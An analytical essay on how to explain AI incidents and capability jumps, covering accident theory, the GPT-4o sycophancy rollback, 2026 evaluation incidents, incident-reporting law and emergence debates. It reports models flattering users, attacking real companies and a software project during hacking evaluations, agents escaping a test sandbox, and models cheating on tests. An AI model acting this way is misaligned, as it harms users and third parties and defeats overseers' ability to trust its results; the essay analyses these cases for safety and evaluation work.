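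Woodward's account of causes as things one could change supports a stronger reply. Cooling the water prevents cracks, so the temperature is a cause by his standard. A company's logging policy is also a cause if changing it would change how often agents misuse passwords. Anyone who cites a structure as a cause therefore has to say which change would make the outcome rarer. "The company had a poor culture" is incomplete as an explanation until somebody specifies what the company would have done differently with a better one.

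### Three theories of accidents

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as a row of layers with holes in them, and an accident as what happens when the holes line up. He attributed the holes to active failures, which are mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, and to latent conditions, such as bad design or too few staff, which can go unnoticed for years. Extra layers add little protection if one latent condition opens the same hole in all of them. Similarly, extra methods of investigation add little if they share a flaw.

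Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so each fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow warned that extra safeguards can make such accidents more likely, because they add complexity.

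Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. In her STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), each controller has to keep something within safe limits. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It acts on the thing it controls, receives feedback, and relies on an internal picture of its state. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen although no part has broken. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for investigating accidents with this model. It has five steps:

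1. Define the loss and the hazard, and record the events without assigning blame.
2. Map the controls that were supposed to prevent the hazard, including the people who gave instructions and the feedback they received.
3. For each control, establish why it failed and why the people involved thought they were acting sensibly.
4. Look for weaknesses that affected several controls, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual changes in practice.
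5. Recommend changes and check that they work.

Leveson rejects the search for a single root cause. Any chain of causes goes back further than investigators follow it, so where they stop is partly their choice. They often stop at an operator's mistake or at something cheap to fix, and then nobody looks at the other controls.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published that week, attributed the problem mainly to the company focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave much more detail. Willison (2025) had criticised the first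 post as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The second post contains enough information for much of a CAST analysis. The hazard is a model that seeks people's approval at the expense of their interests, and at least six controls could have kept it from the public.

| Control | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|
| Reward signals in training | The changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
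| Separate tests of each change | Each change looked beneficial on its own |
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | The results were generally good, but no evaluation used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
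| Launch decision | The good results outweighed the testers' doubts |

The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

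Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but neither had led to a test in the release process, so OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block the launch. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

CAST's fourth step reveals a weakness that OpenAI does not mention. OpenAI's trials with users counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with preferences between answers and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so it was likely to do well in the trials whether or not its answers were good for people. In Reason's terms, one latent condition had opened the same hole in two layers. The expert testers were a more independent check, which is a reason to give their doubts more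 weight than their number alone would suggest.

Naming a single root cause would hide most of the ways this failure could have been prevented. The ratings may have made the model more sycophantic, but a sycophancy test could have caught the problem, and the managers could have delayed the launch even without one. OpenAI promised to change several of these controls by adding sycophancy tests, letting behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release.

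OpenAI's account of the review is better supported than its account of the training, because the company knew what it had tested and decided. It calls the training account an "early assessment", says only that the changes "may have played a part", and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. But even for the review, a full CAST analysis would have to include who made the launch decision, what deadlines they faced and whether the testers could have appealed against it.

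### Four companies and one evaluator

A structural explanation gains support when the same kind of failure recurs with different people and different models. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that a model had entered real organisations' systems during an outside evaluation of its hacking ability. Some of the evidence that these cases share a cause is more direct than the rest.

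Anthropic's case is the clearest. All four of its intrusions happened in exercises built by one partner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies that partner as Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintended and states that all its customers' disclosures refer to the same underlying issue.

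Google confirmed three intrusions from May. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google's statement mentions only changes to a partner's testing processes, but an Irregular spokesperson confirmed that the same security issues were responsible. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, cites Meta's August 5 disclosure that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had attacked a real target. Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta blamed its evaluation partner, which Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies as Irregular.

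OpenAI had one case of this kind, which is easy to confuse with the attack on Hugging Face. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face breach to Irregular's testing as well, apparently by mistake. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates the two. In Irregular's test the internet connection was already open, whereas in OpenAI's own test the agents broke out through an unknown software flaw. Counting the Hugging Face attack as another misconfiguration would overstate the pattern.

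Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real web domain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and it reports a matching name in only one of them. All three incidents involved an open internet connection. The matching name explains why some models found the company they attacked.

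A shared evaluator explains why four competitors, with differently trained models, had the same kind of accident within months of one another. Separate accounts of how each model got online don't explain this. The shared evaluator also helps to explain why the problem lasted. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January, but Anthropic noticed the open connection only in July. Neither Anthropic nor the evaluator had checked every route the models might take to get online. In Leveson's terms, both had a false picture of the system they were controlling, and no feedback corrected it.

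A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically allow internet access. Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each set-up with its customers. It also says evaluations usually have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Human error may explain why somebody left a control off, but not why the mistake either stayed in place or kept happening from January to at least May without anyone catching it.

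Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at such a low rate, an incident is likely when evaluators run a great many simulations. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 simulations is over 99%. Reviewers would struggle to find it manually, because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of intended attacks.

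Perrow's theory fits these incidents only in part. The faults did combine unexpectedly, since an open connection led to that particular target only because a name happened to match. But the system wasn't tightly coupled. Anthropic reports that its runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to stop them. These accidents were avoidable without giving up the tests, and Lahav called the fix "very straightforward".

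Four companies that depend on one evaluator don't provide four independent pieces of evidence about AI developers, or about outside testing in general. Anthropic's wider search is more informative. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of evaluation, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incident of similar or worse severity. This suggests that Irregular's exercises were unusual in some way, although most of the 481 million transcripts probably didn't involve instructions to attack anything.

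Irregular goes further and argues that its main incident shows nothing notable about the behaviour of any specific model. The open connection doesn't support that conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Some of the difference may be because Mythos 5 was continuing its own earlier work, but the environment can't explain the difference.

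The open connection explains why any model could reach a real company, and differences between models help to explain what each did next. Google says its model stopped each time it realised that a company was real, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic believes, without contradiction, that isolating the environments would have prevented all of its incidents and that Claude should behave well when isolation fails.

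### A framework for incidents involving agents

CAST was designed for accidents in general. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts similar ideas to AI agents and sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same whatever the agent is used for. Contextual factors are the conditions and inputs of a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors.

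Investigators need information to test the hypotheses that the framework yields. Ezell and colleagues name three kinds: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table applies their groups to the intrusion by Opus 4.7 and pairs each with the information that seems most useful for testing it.

| Group | What it includes | Possible causes in the Opus 4.7 case | Information needed |
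|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompts, scaffolding (part of the harness) | Training that left the model careless about permission | Training records, and access to rerun the model |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | An open connection, no list of permitted targets, and a real company with the target's name | Network settings, tool details and the exact prompt |
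| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observation, understanding, decisions and action | The assumption that a real company was part of the exercise | Actions, results and chain of thought |

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the groups can overlap. A badly chosen reward, for example, is part of the system but also encodes a task's goal. They advise analysts to put each factor in the group where it best helps to find a remedy. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain the chain of thought or other sensitive records, so analysts can seldom use them to tell which hypothesis is right.

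A more serious weakness is that the framework barely covers organisations. It draws on a system for classifying aviation accidents whose four levels are organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. None of Ezell and colleagues' four kinds of system factor corresponds to the first two levels, although they say their list isn't exhaustive. They give GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example of a system factor and note that its cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. An investigator who used only their categories would record the new reward signal but could easily miss the decision to overrule the testers. CAST is better suited to that part of the case, though the framework helps more with what happened inside the agent's run.

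### What the law requires companies to explain

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the most detailed requirements. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ezell and colleagues criticised a draft for requiring a "root cause analysis" without describing how to conduct one. The final version, from July 2025, is somewhat more specific. A signatory's report on a serious incident must cover the chain of events, the model outputs that led to the harm, and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

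The code doesn't specify what evidence would show that a factor contributed. A company could comply by listing plausible factors, without rerunning the model to see whether removing any of them changed the outcome. Although the code uses the phrase "root cause", it doesn't limit the company to a single cause.

Separate provisions of the AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring. Providers must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes indirect links, such as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment because a system misread a scan. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that might affect later study of the causes. A similar rule for general-purpose models would help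 outside investigators, who can't rerun a model that its developer has deactivated.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires much less. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as such an incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to explain why the incident happened. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for a similarly brief report.

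The legal definitions may leave out near misses, which can reveal a shared fault before anyone gets hurt. California's category for loss of control, for example, covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury, so it probably would not have applied to the intrusions during Irregular's tests. According to The Irish Times, Google told the Guardian that it hadn't felt a need to disclose its cases publicly because the model had done no damage.

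The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must by law establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. It is independent of the companies involved and can compel them to provide evidence. Its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages, which reduces the pressure to write them as a case for or against somebody. The AI laws, by contrast, leave the first explanation to the company whose system failed.

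In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Leveson would object to ranking the driver's failure first, since a system that relies on one bored person to stay alert for hours is likely to fail with almost anyone. But the NTSB's format includes the other factors, and readers can use the published evidence to dispute the ranking.

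### Can a structural account be wrong?

Critics complain that structural accounts can't be falsified. After any accident, an investigator can find a rushed deadline, an unclear instruction or a manager who ignored a warning. Reason himself came to worry that investigators were looking too far from the event, because most organisations have such problems and most don't have accidents. Andrew Hopkins raised a related objection to Perrow in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody passed the warning on effectively. Hopkins concluded that ordinary bad management explained the Three Mile Island accident, and that calling it inevitable had discouraged people from looking for that cause.

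The complaint is fair when an account only lists conditions that were present, but not when it specifies what should happen elsewhere. If Irregular's set-up was the main problem, its other customers should have found similar cases when they looked, and intrusions of this kind should be much rarer in tests whose isolation somebody has checked. The Google cases fit the first prediction. They would have been stronger evidence if Irregular had named the affected tests in advance, so that outsiders could see whether any had avoided the problem.

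OpenAI could test its explanation of the GPT-4o release by putting the withdrawn model through the new review process without telling the reviewers which model it was. If they approved it again, that would show that the missing sycophancy test mattered less than OpenAI thought. The company would also need to include versions that had caused no complaints, to see whether the new tests block everything. This would cost much less than retraining a model, and it would test the organisation as well as the software.

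Records make such tests possible. SC Media proposes that contracts for AI evaluations should let a customer find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected its tests. That would require a record of which version ran, with which settings, and who approved them. If such records existed for all of Irregular's tests, an investigator could compare how often intrusions occurred when the connection was open and when it was closed. A company that keeps no such records may have to rely on its employees' memories of what they meant to set up.

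The other common complaint is that structural accounts spread blame so widely that nobody is held accountable, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Anthropic describes its approach as a blameless post-mortem and says it is fixing its processes as if it alone were responsible. A blameless post-mortem can encourage employees to admit mistakes, but it also gives a company a convenient way to avoid saying who made which decision. Blaming one partner can be just as evasive. Meta had pointed to its evaluator, but Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to the company raised concerns about Meta's own containment, monitoring and decisions to reduce safeguards.

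A good CAST analysis makes such evasion harder because it states what each party was responsible for and what that party could have done. Irregular was responsible for isolating its environments. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and could have checked whether this was true. If either had done its part, the intrusions would probably not have happened. Responsibility doesn't have to be divided between them, since two parties who could each have prevented the same harm may both be fully to blame for failing to do so.

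## Whether a jump is real or an effect of measurement

Nobody disputes that models entered real companies' systems during Irregular's tests, but people often have to establish whether a capability jump happened before they can explain it. In *Histoire des oracles* (1687), Bernard de Fontenelle tells of a Silesian boy who had supposedly grown a golden tooth. Several scholars wrote books explaining the tooth before a goldsmith examined it and found that it was an ordinary tooth covered in gold leaf.

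A benchmark score depends on the model, the questions and the scoring rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a measured ability as a model's average score on a stated distribution of questions under a stated scoring rule. If two results differ in anything besides the model, part of the gap between them may come from the test.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of cases in which models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes and then well above it at larger sizes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6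 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

A long run of scores near chance can also lead people to explain a failure wrongly. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large, later scored above chance without the change of architecture that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

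### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule had produced many of the reported jumps in capability. If an answer takes ten independent steps and counts only when every step is right, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole answers right |
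|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |

Each row improves on the last by the same two steps, but the first improvement adds 3 points to the score and the second adds 32.

By the definition of loss, a model with a given loss per token gets a typical token right with probability e^(−loss), so it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability of about e^(−L × loss). If loss falls smoothly as models grow, this probability stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the formula treats tokens as independent when they aren't, but the curves they get from it look much like the published ones.

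The addition figures show the same effect. If each sum has three digits to get right, the three models' accuracy per digit was roughly 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy on whole sums rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size at first and 19 later, which looks like a sudden acceleration, but gains in accuracy per digit slowed from about 19 points per doubling to 13.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead, the improvement was smooth, so the sharp rise must have come from the scoring rule.

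"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that some models scored zero because the tests had too few questions. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 ten-step questions. With more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, even when answers counted only if they were entirely correct.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveys BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, but this is weaker evidence. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, but that percentage means little unless we know how many of the tests used those rules. The results from Google's LaMDA models are better evidence, because their jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability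 a model gives the right answer.

### Jumps that a finer score does not remove

Other researchers found sharp changes that remained under finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. The models began to improve only once their training loss fell below a certain level, whether they were scored on accuracy or on the probability they assigned to the right answer. This shows that improvement can begin at a definite point, but it doesn't show a leap, because a score can climb gradually from that point.

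The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the metric explanation fails for some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticises the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the size of a typical step. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is plainly a jump.

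Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition many times from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters, even when scored by a continuous measure (the loss on the worst token in each answer) instead of exact matching. If large models behave this way, a new model may beat its predecessor partly because its training run happened to fall in the better cluster. Training several copies of each model would settle this but would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

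*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to attribute to any one scoring rule. Scoring rules therefore seem to explain many of the jumps reported in 2022, especially in arithmetic, but not all sudden changes. In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim no more than this and say they have not ruled out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

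### Why a metric effect still matters

A metric effect is an explanation of a jump. It has the covering-law form, because a smooth law for loss and the scoring rule together entail a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. If loss is measured on the answers themselves rather than averaged over all text, the scoring rule supplies the link between loss and performance that a scaling law lacks. An investigator then has to explain why accuracy per step rose from 0.7 to 0.9, instead of why an ability appeared overnight.

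For anyone who needs the whole answer, the practical change is as sudden as the jump in score. A person who can recognise a correct ten-step answer needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get one from the weakest model in the table, 35 from the next and three from the best. An attacker who must complete ten steps to break into a computer, for example, gains little from a model that completes nine.

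Smooth progress on the separate steps of a break-in is reassuring only if somebody measures it. Testers who count only successful break-ins would record success rates of 0.1%, then 3%, then 35%, and the jump might surprise them. If they also scored each step, they could anticipate the rise.

### What "emergence" should mean

Part of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. Wei and colleagues trace their definition to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Krakauer and colleagues draw on the same essay but hold that emergence need not be sudden or surprising. They call a property emergent when a system's parts become organised so that a much shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's mass and pressure to predict how it flows, without tracking any molecules.

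They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: adding more components produces a new organisation; the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition; it uses compressed representations internally; it develops new basic elements for encoding regularities; and what it learns on one task helps with others.

Two networks could have the same score on three-digit addition, though one might have memorised many sums while the other adds each column and carries. A short description would predict the second network's answers, including its answers to new sums, but predicting the first network's answers would need a long list. Neither the score alone nor a sudden rise in it can show which network has the emergent ability.

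Krakauer and colleagues are right to separate these questions, but their test is vague because they don't say how many of the five conditions must hold. It also requires evidence from inside the model, which outsiders usually lack. A developer who wants to explain a jump can avoid the word "emergent" and say which score rose, by how much and on which questions.

### Changing the harness

Some jumps in score involve no change in the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. An agent includes its harness, so strictly speaking the two scores belong to different agents.

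In July, OpenAI measured how the test harness affected the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI used the result to recommend one of its own products, but the tasks are public, so others can repeat the test.

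| Model and tasks | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, public tasks | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Sol, semi-private tasks | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Astra at maximum effort, semi-private tasks | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Comparing both models on the same tasks in the same harness shows whether a jump comes from a better model or a changed test. In the standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points. Sol's score with the memory features is missing, which matters because those features may help one model more than the other. If they improved Sol's score on these tasks in the same proportion as on the public ones, Sol would reach about 22%, and Astra would lead by about 76 points.

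### Scoring runs that cheat

Testers also have to decide how to count runs in which the model passes by cheating. The choice made a large difference when METR (2026) tested Sol in June, because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

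Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. An evaluator could therefore use the same runs to report either no progress over that model or a horizon more than 20 times as long.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated usually biases its measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the testers discard those runs. The 60% figure is fair only if the ten tasks were no harder for the model than the others. Models probably cheat more often when they are stuck, in which case 60% is too high. The 30% figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the ten honestly if it had tried.

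The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants working software should count tampering with the tests as failure, while someone studying how well a model finds loopholes might count it as success. Neither rule shows what the model could have done by permitted means. To find that out, testers would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. Using the same rule for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of rule affects the scores of models that cheat often much more than those of models that rarely cheat.

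### Faulty and familiar questions

Correcting a test can also raise scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the set launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. The 5% and 98% scores therefore come from different versions of the test.

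The corrections probably explain little of this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean about 9% on the sound problems, far below 98%. Testers could check this by running the older model on the corrected set or comparing both models on the problems that Epoch left unchanged.

A model may also have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair 500 faults from real software projects. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, published in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also covered 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct repairs.

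Faulty tests usually lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two together are especially misleading. If a test accepts only one particular solution, a model that works out a different correct repair may fail, while a model that has memorized the published solution passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization. To check for this, testers can write new problems of the same kind and difficulty after the models' training cutoffs. If the newer model's lead shrinks on these problems, contamination probably explains part of its original lead.

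### A checklist for a claimed jump

Zhao proposes four checks on a claim of emergence: use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal changes that come before the visible jump. The last check is more about what caused a gain than whether there was one. The cases from 2026 show that investigators also need to check the harness, contamination, and how cheating was treated.

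| Check | What to do | Evidence of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Rescore the same outputs with partial credit, using enough questions to detect rare successes | The gain remains, though it may be less steep |
| Task subset | Remove faulty questions and score easy and hard ones separately | The gain appears within the groups |
| Prompt | Give both models the same prompts, with and without worked examples | The gain doesn't depend on one kind of prompt |
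| Harness | Run both models in each harness | The new model leads in each |
| Cheating | Close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks | The new model solves more tasks by permitted means |
| Contamination | Test both models on new questions of the same kind | The lead is about as large as before |

Scoring subsets of tasks separately can reveal steady progress that isn't visible in the average. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Three successive models get 80%, 70% and 90% of the easy questions right, and 10%, 20% and 30% of the hard ones. Their overall scores are 45%, 45% and 60%, which looks like stagnation followed by a jump, although scores on the hard questions rose by 10 points each time.

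A larger model may score higher on a task because it is better at learning from worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Removing the examples tests this. If the larger model then no longer beats a smaller one at arithmetic, its advantage may have come from in-context learning rather than greater skill at arithmetic. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposed emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

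Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 passes the harness check, at least on the standard harness, and contamination is less likely because the tasks are not fully public. It is harder to rule out an effect of the metric. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change, but also observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. A modest improvement in working out the rules could therefore produce a large rise in the score. Two models aren't enough to distinguish a sudden step from a steep but steady climb. Testers would need results from models in between, with partial credit for each rule a model worked out.

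## What produced the gain

Even after checks on metric, harness and contamination show that a gain is real, researchers still have to explain what caused it. They can study a single training run to find out what changed in the network when an ability appeared. They can also compare two generations of models to identify which of the developer's changes made the newer one better. Studies of single runs have produced much better evidence so far, though mostly on models far smaller than those in commercial use.

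### Many sudden steps under a smooth curve

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, while some abilities seem to arrive all at once. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues explains how both can be true. It divides knowledge into separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. The kth most useful quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

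Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it. A model with the first n quanta still has the higher loss on every token that needs a later one. Adding up those tokens gives

L ≈ a + c/n^α

where c is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the formula has the same shape as a scaling law. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of quanta removes only 5.6% of the avoidable loss (2^−0.083 = 0.944). One extra quantum among thousands would therefore be invisible in the loss curve.

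They tested the idea on 500 small puzzles. In each one, a network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The most common puzzle appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth most common. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. This proves that many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, but not that language works this way, because they gave the puzzles the structure that their theory requires.

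The evidence from real text is much weaker. On some tokens, Pythia's loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several quanta. They may be right, but a theory that explains sudden drops by one quantum and gradual ones by many can fit almost any curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also point out that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

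Later work has questioned the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of separate skills but finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, the network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a sudden gain on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which.

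### Grokking and abrupt learning

Abrupt learning is a sudden drop in loss on the training data after a long plateau. In grokking, a network suddenly gets better at new examples long after it has fit its training data.

The best-understood case of grokking comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

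The researchers worked out from the weights that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies, which are different ways of wrapping the numbers round a circle. Removing any one of the five from the network's output raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The researchers then measured how much the network relied on these frequencies at each stage of training.

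| Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | What happened inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | It memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | It gradually came to rely on the frequencies |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Dropped suddenly | It shed the memorised answers |

The sudden improvement therefore followed thousands of passes of hidden, gradual progress. Nanda and colleagues attribute the improvement to weight decay, a training rule that constantly pushes weights towards zero. Adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising answers, so weight decay favoured adding angles. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar rule never grokked. This explanation of a capability jump is unusually complete because it covers the mechanism, how it grew, and a factor without which the jump did not occur.

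Even so, nobody could have used it to forecast the jump. The researchers found the five frequencies in the finished network, so someone watching the run after 5,000 passes would not have known what to measure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when such a change will come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how training arrives at these features from random starting weights and attributes this to a "lottery ticket mechanism".

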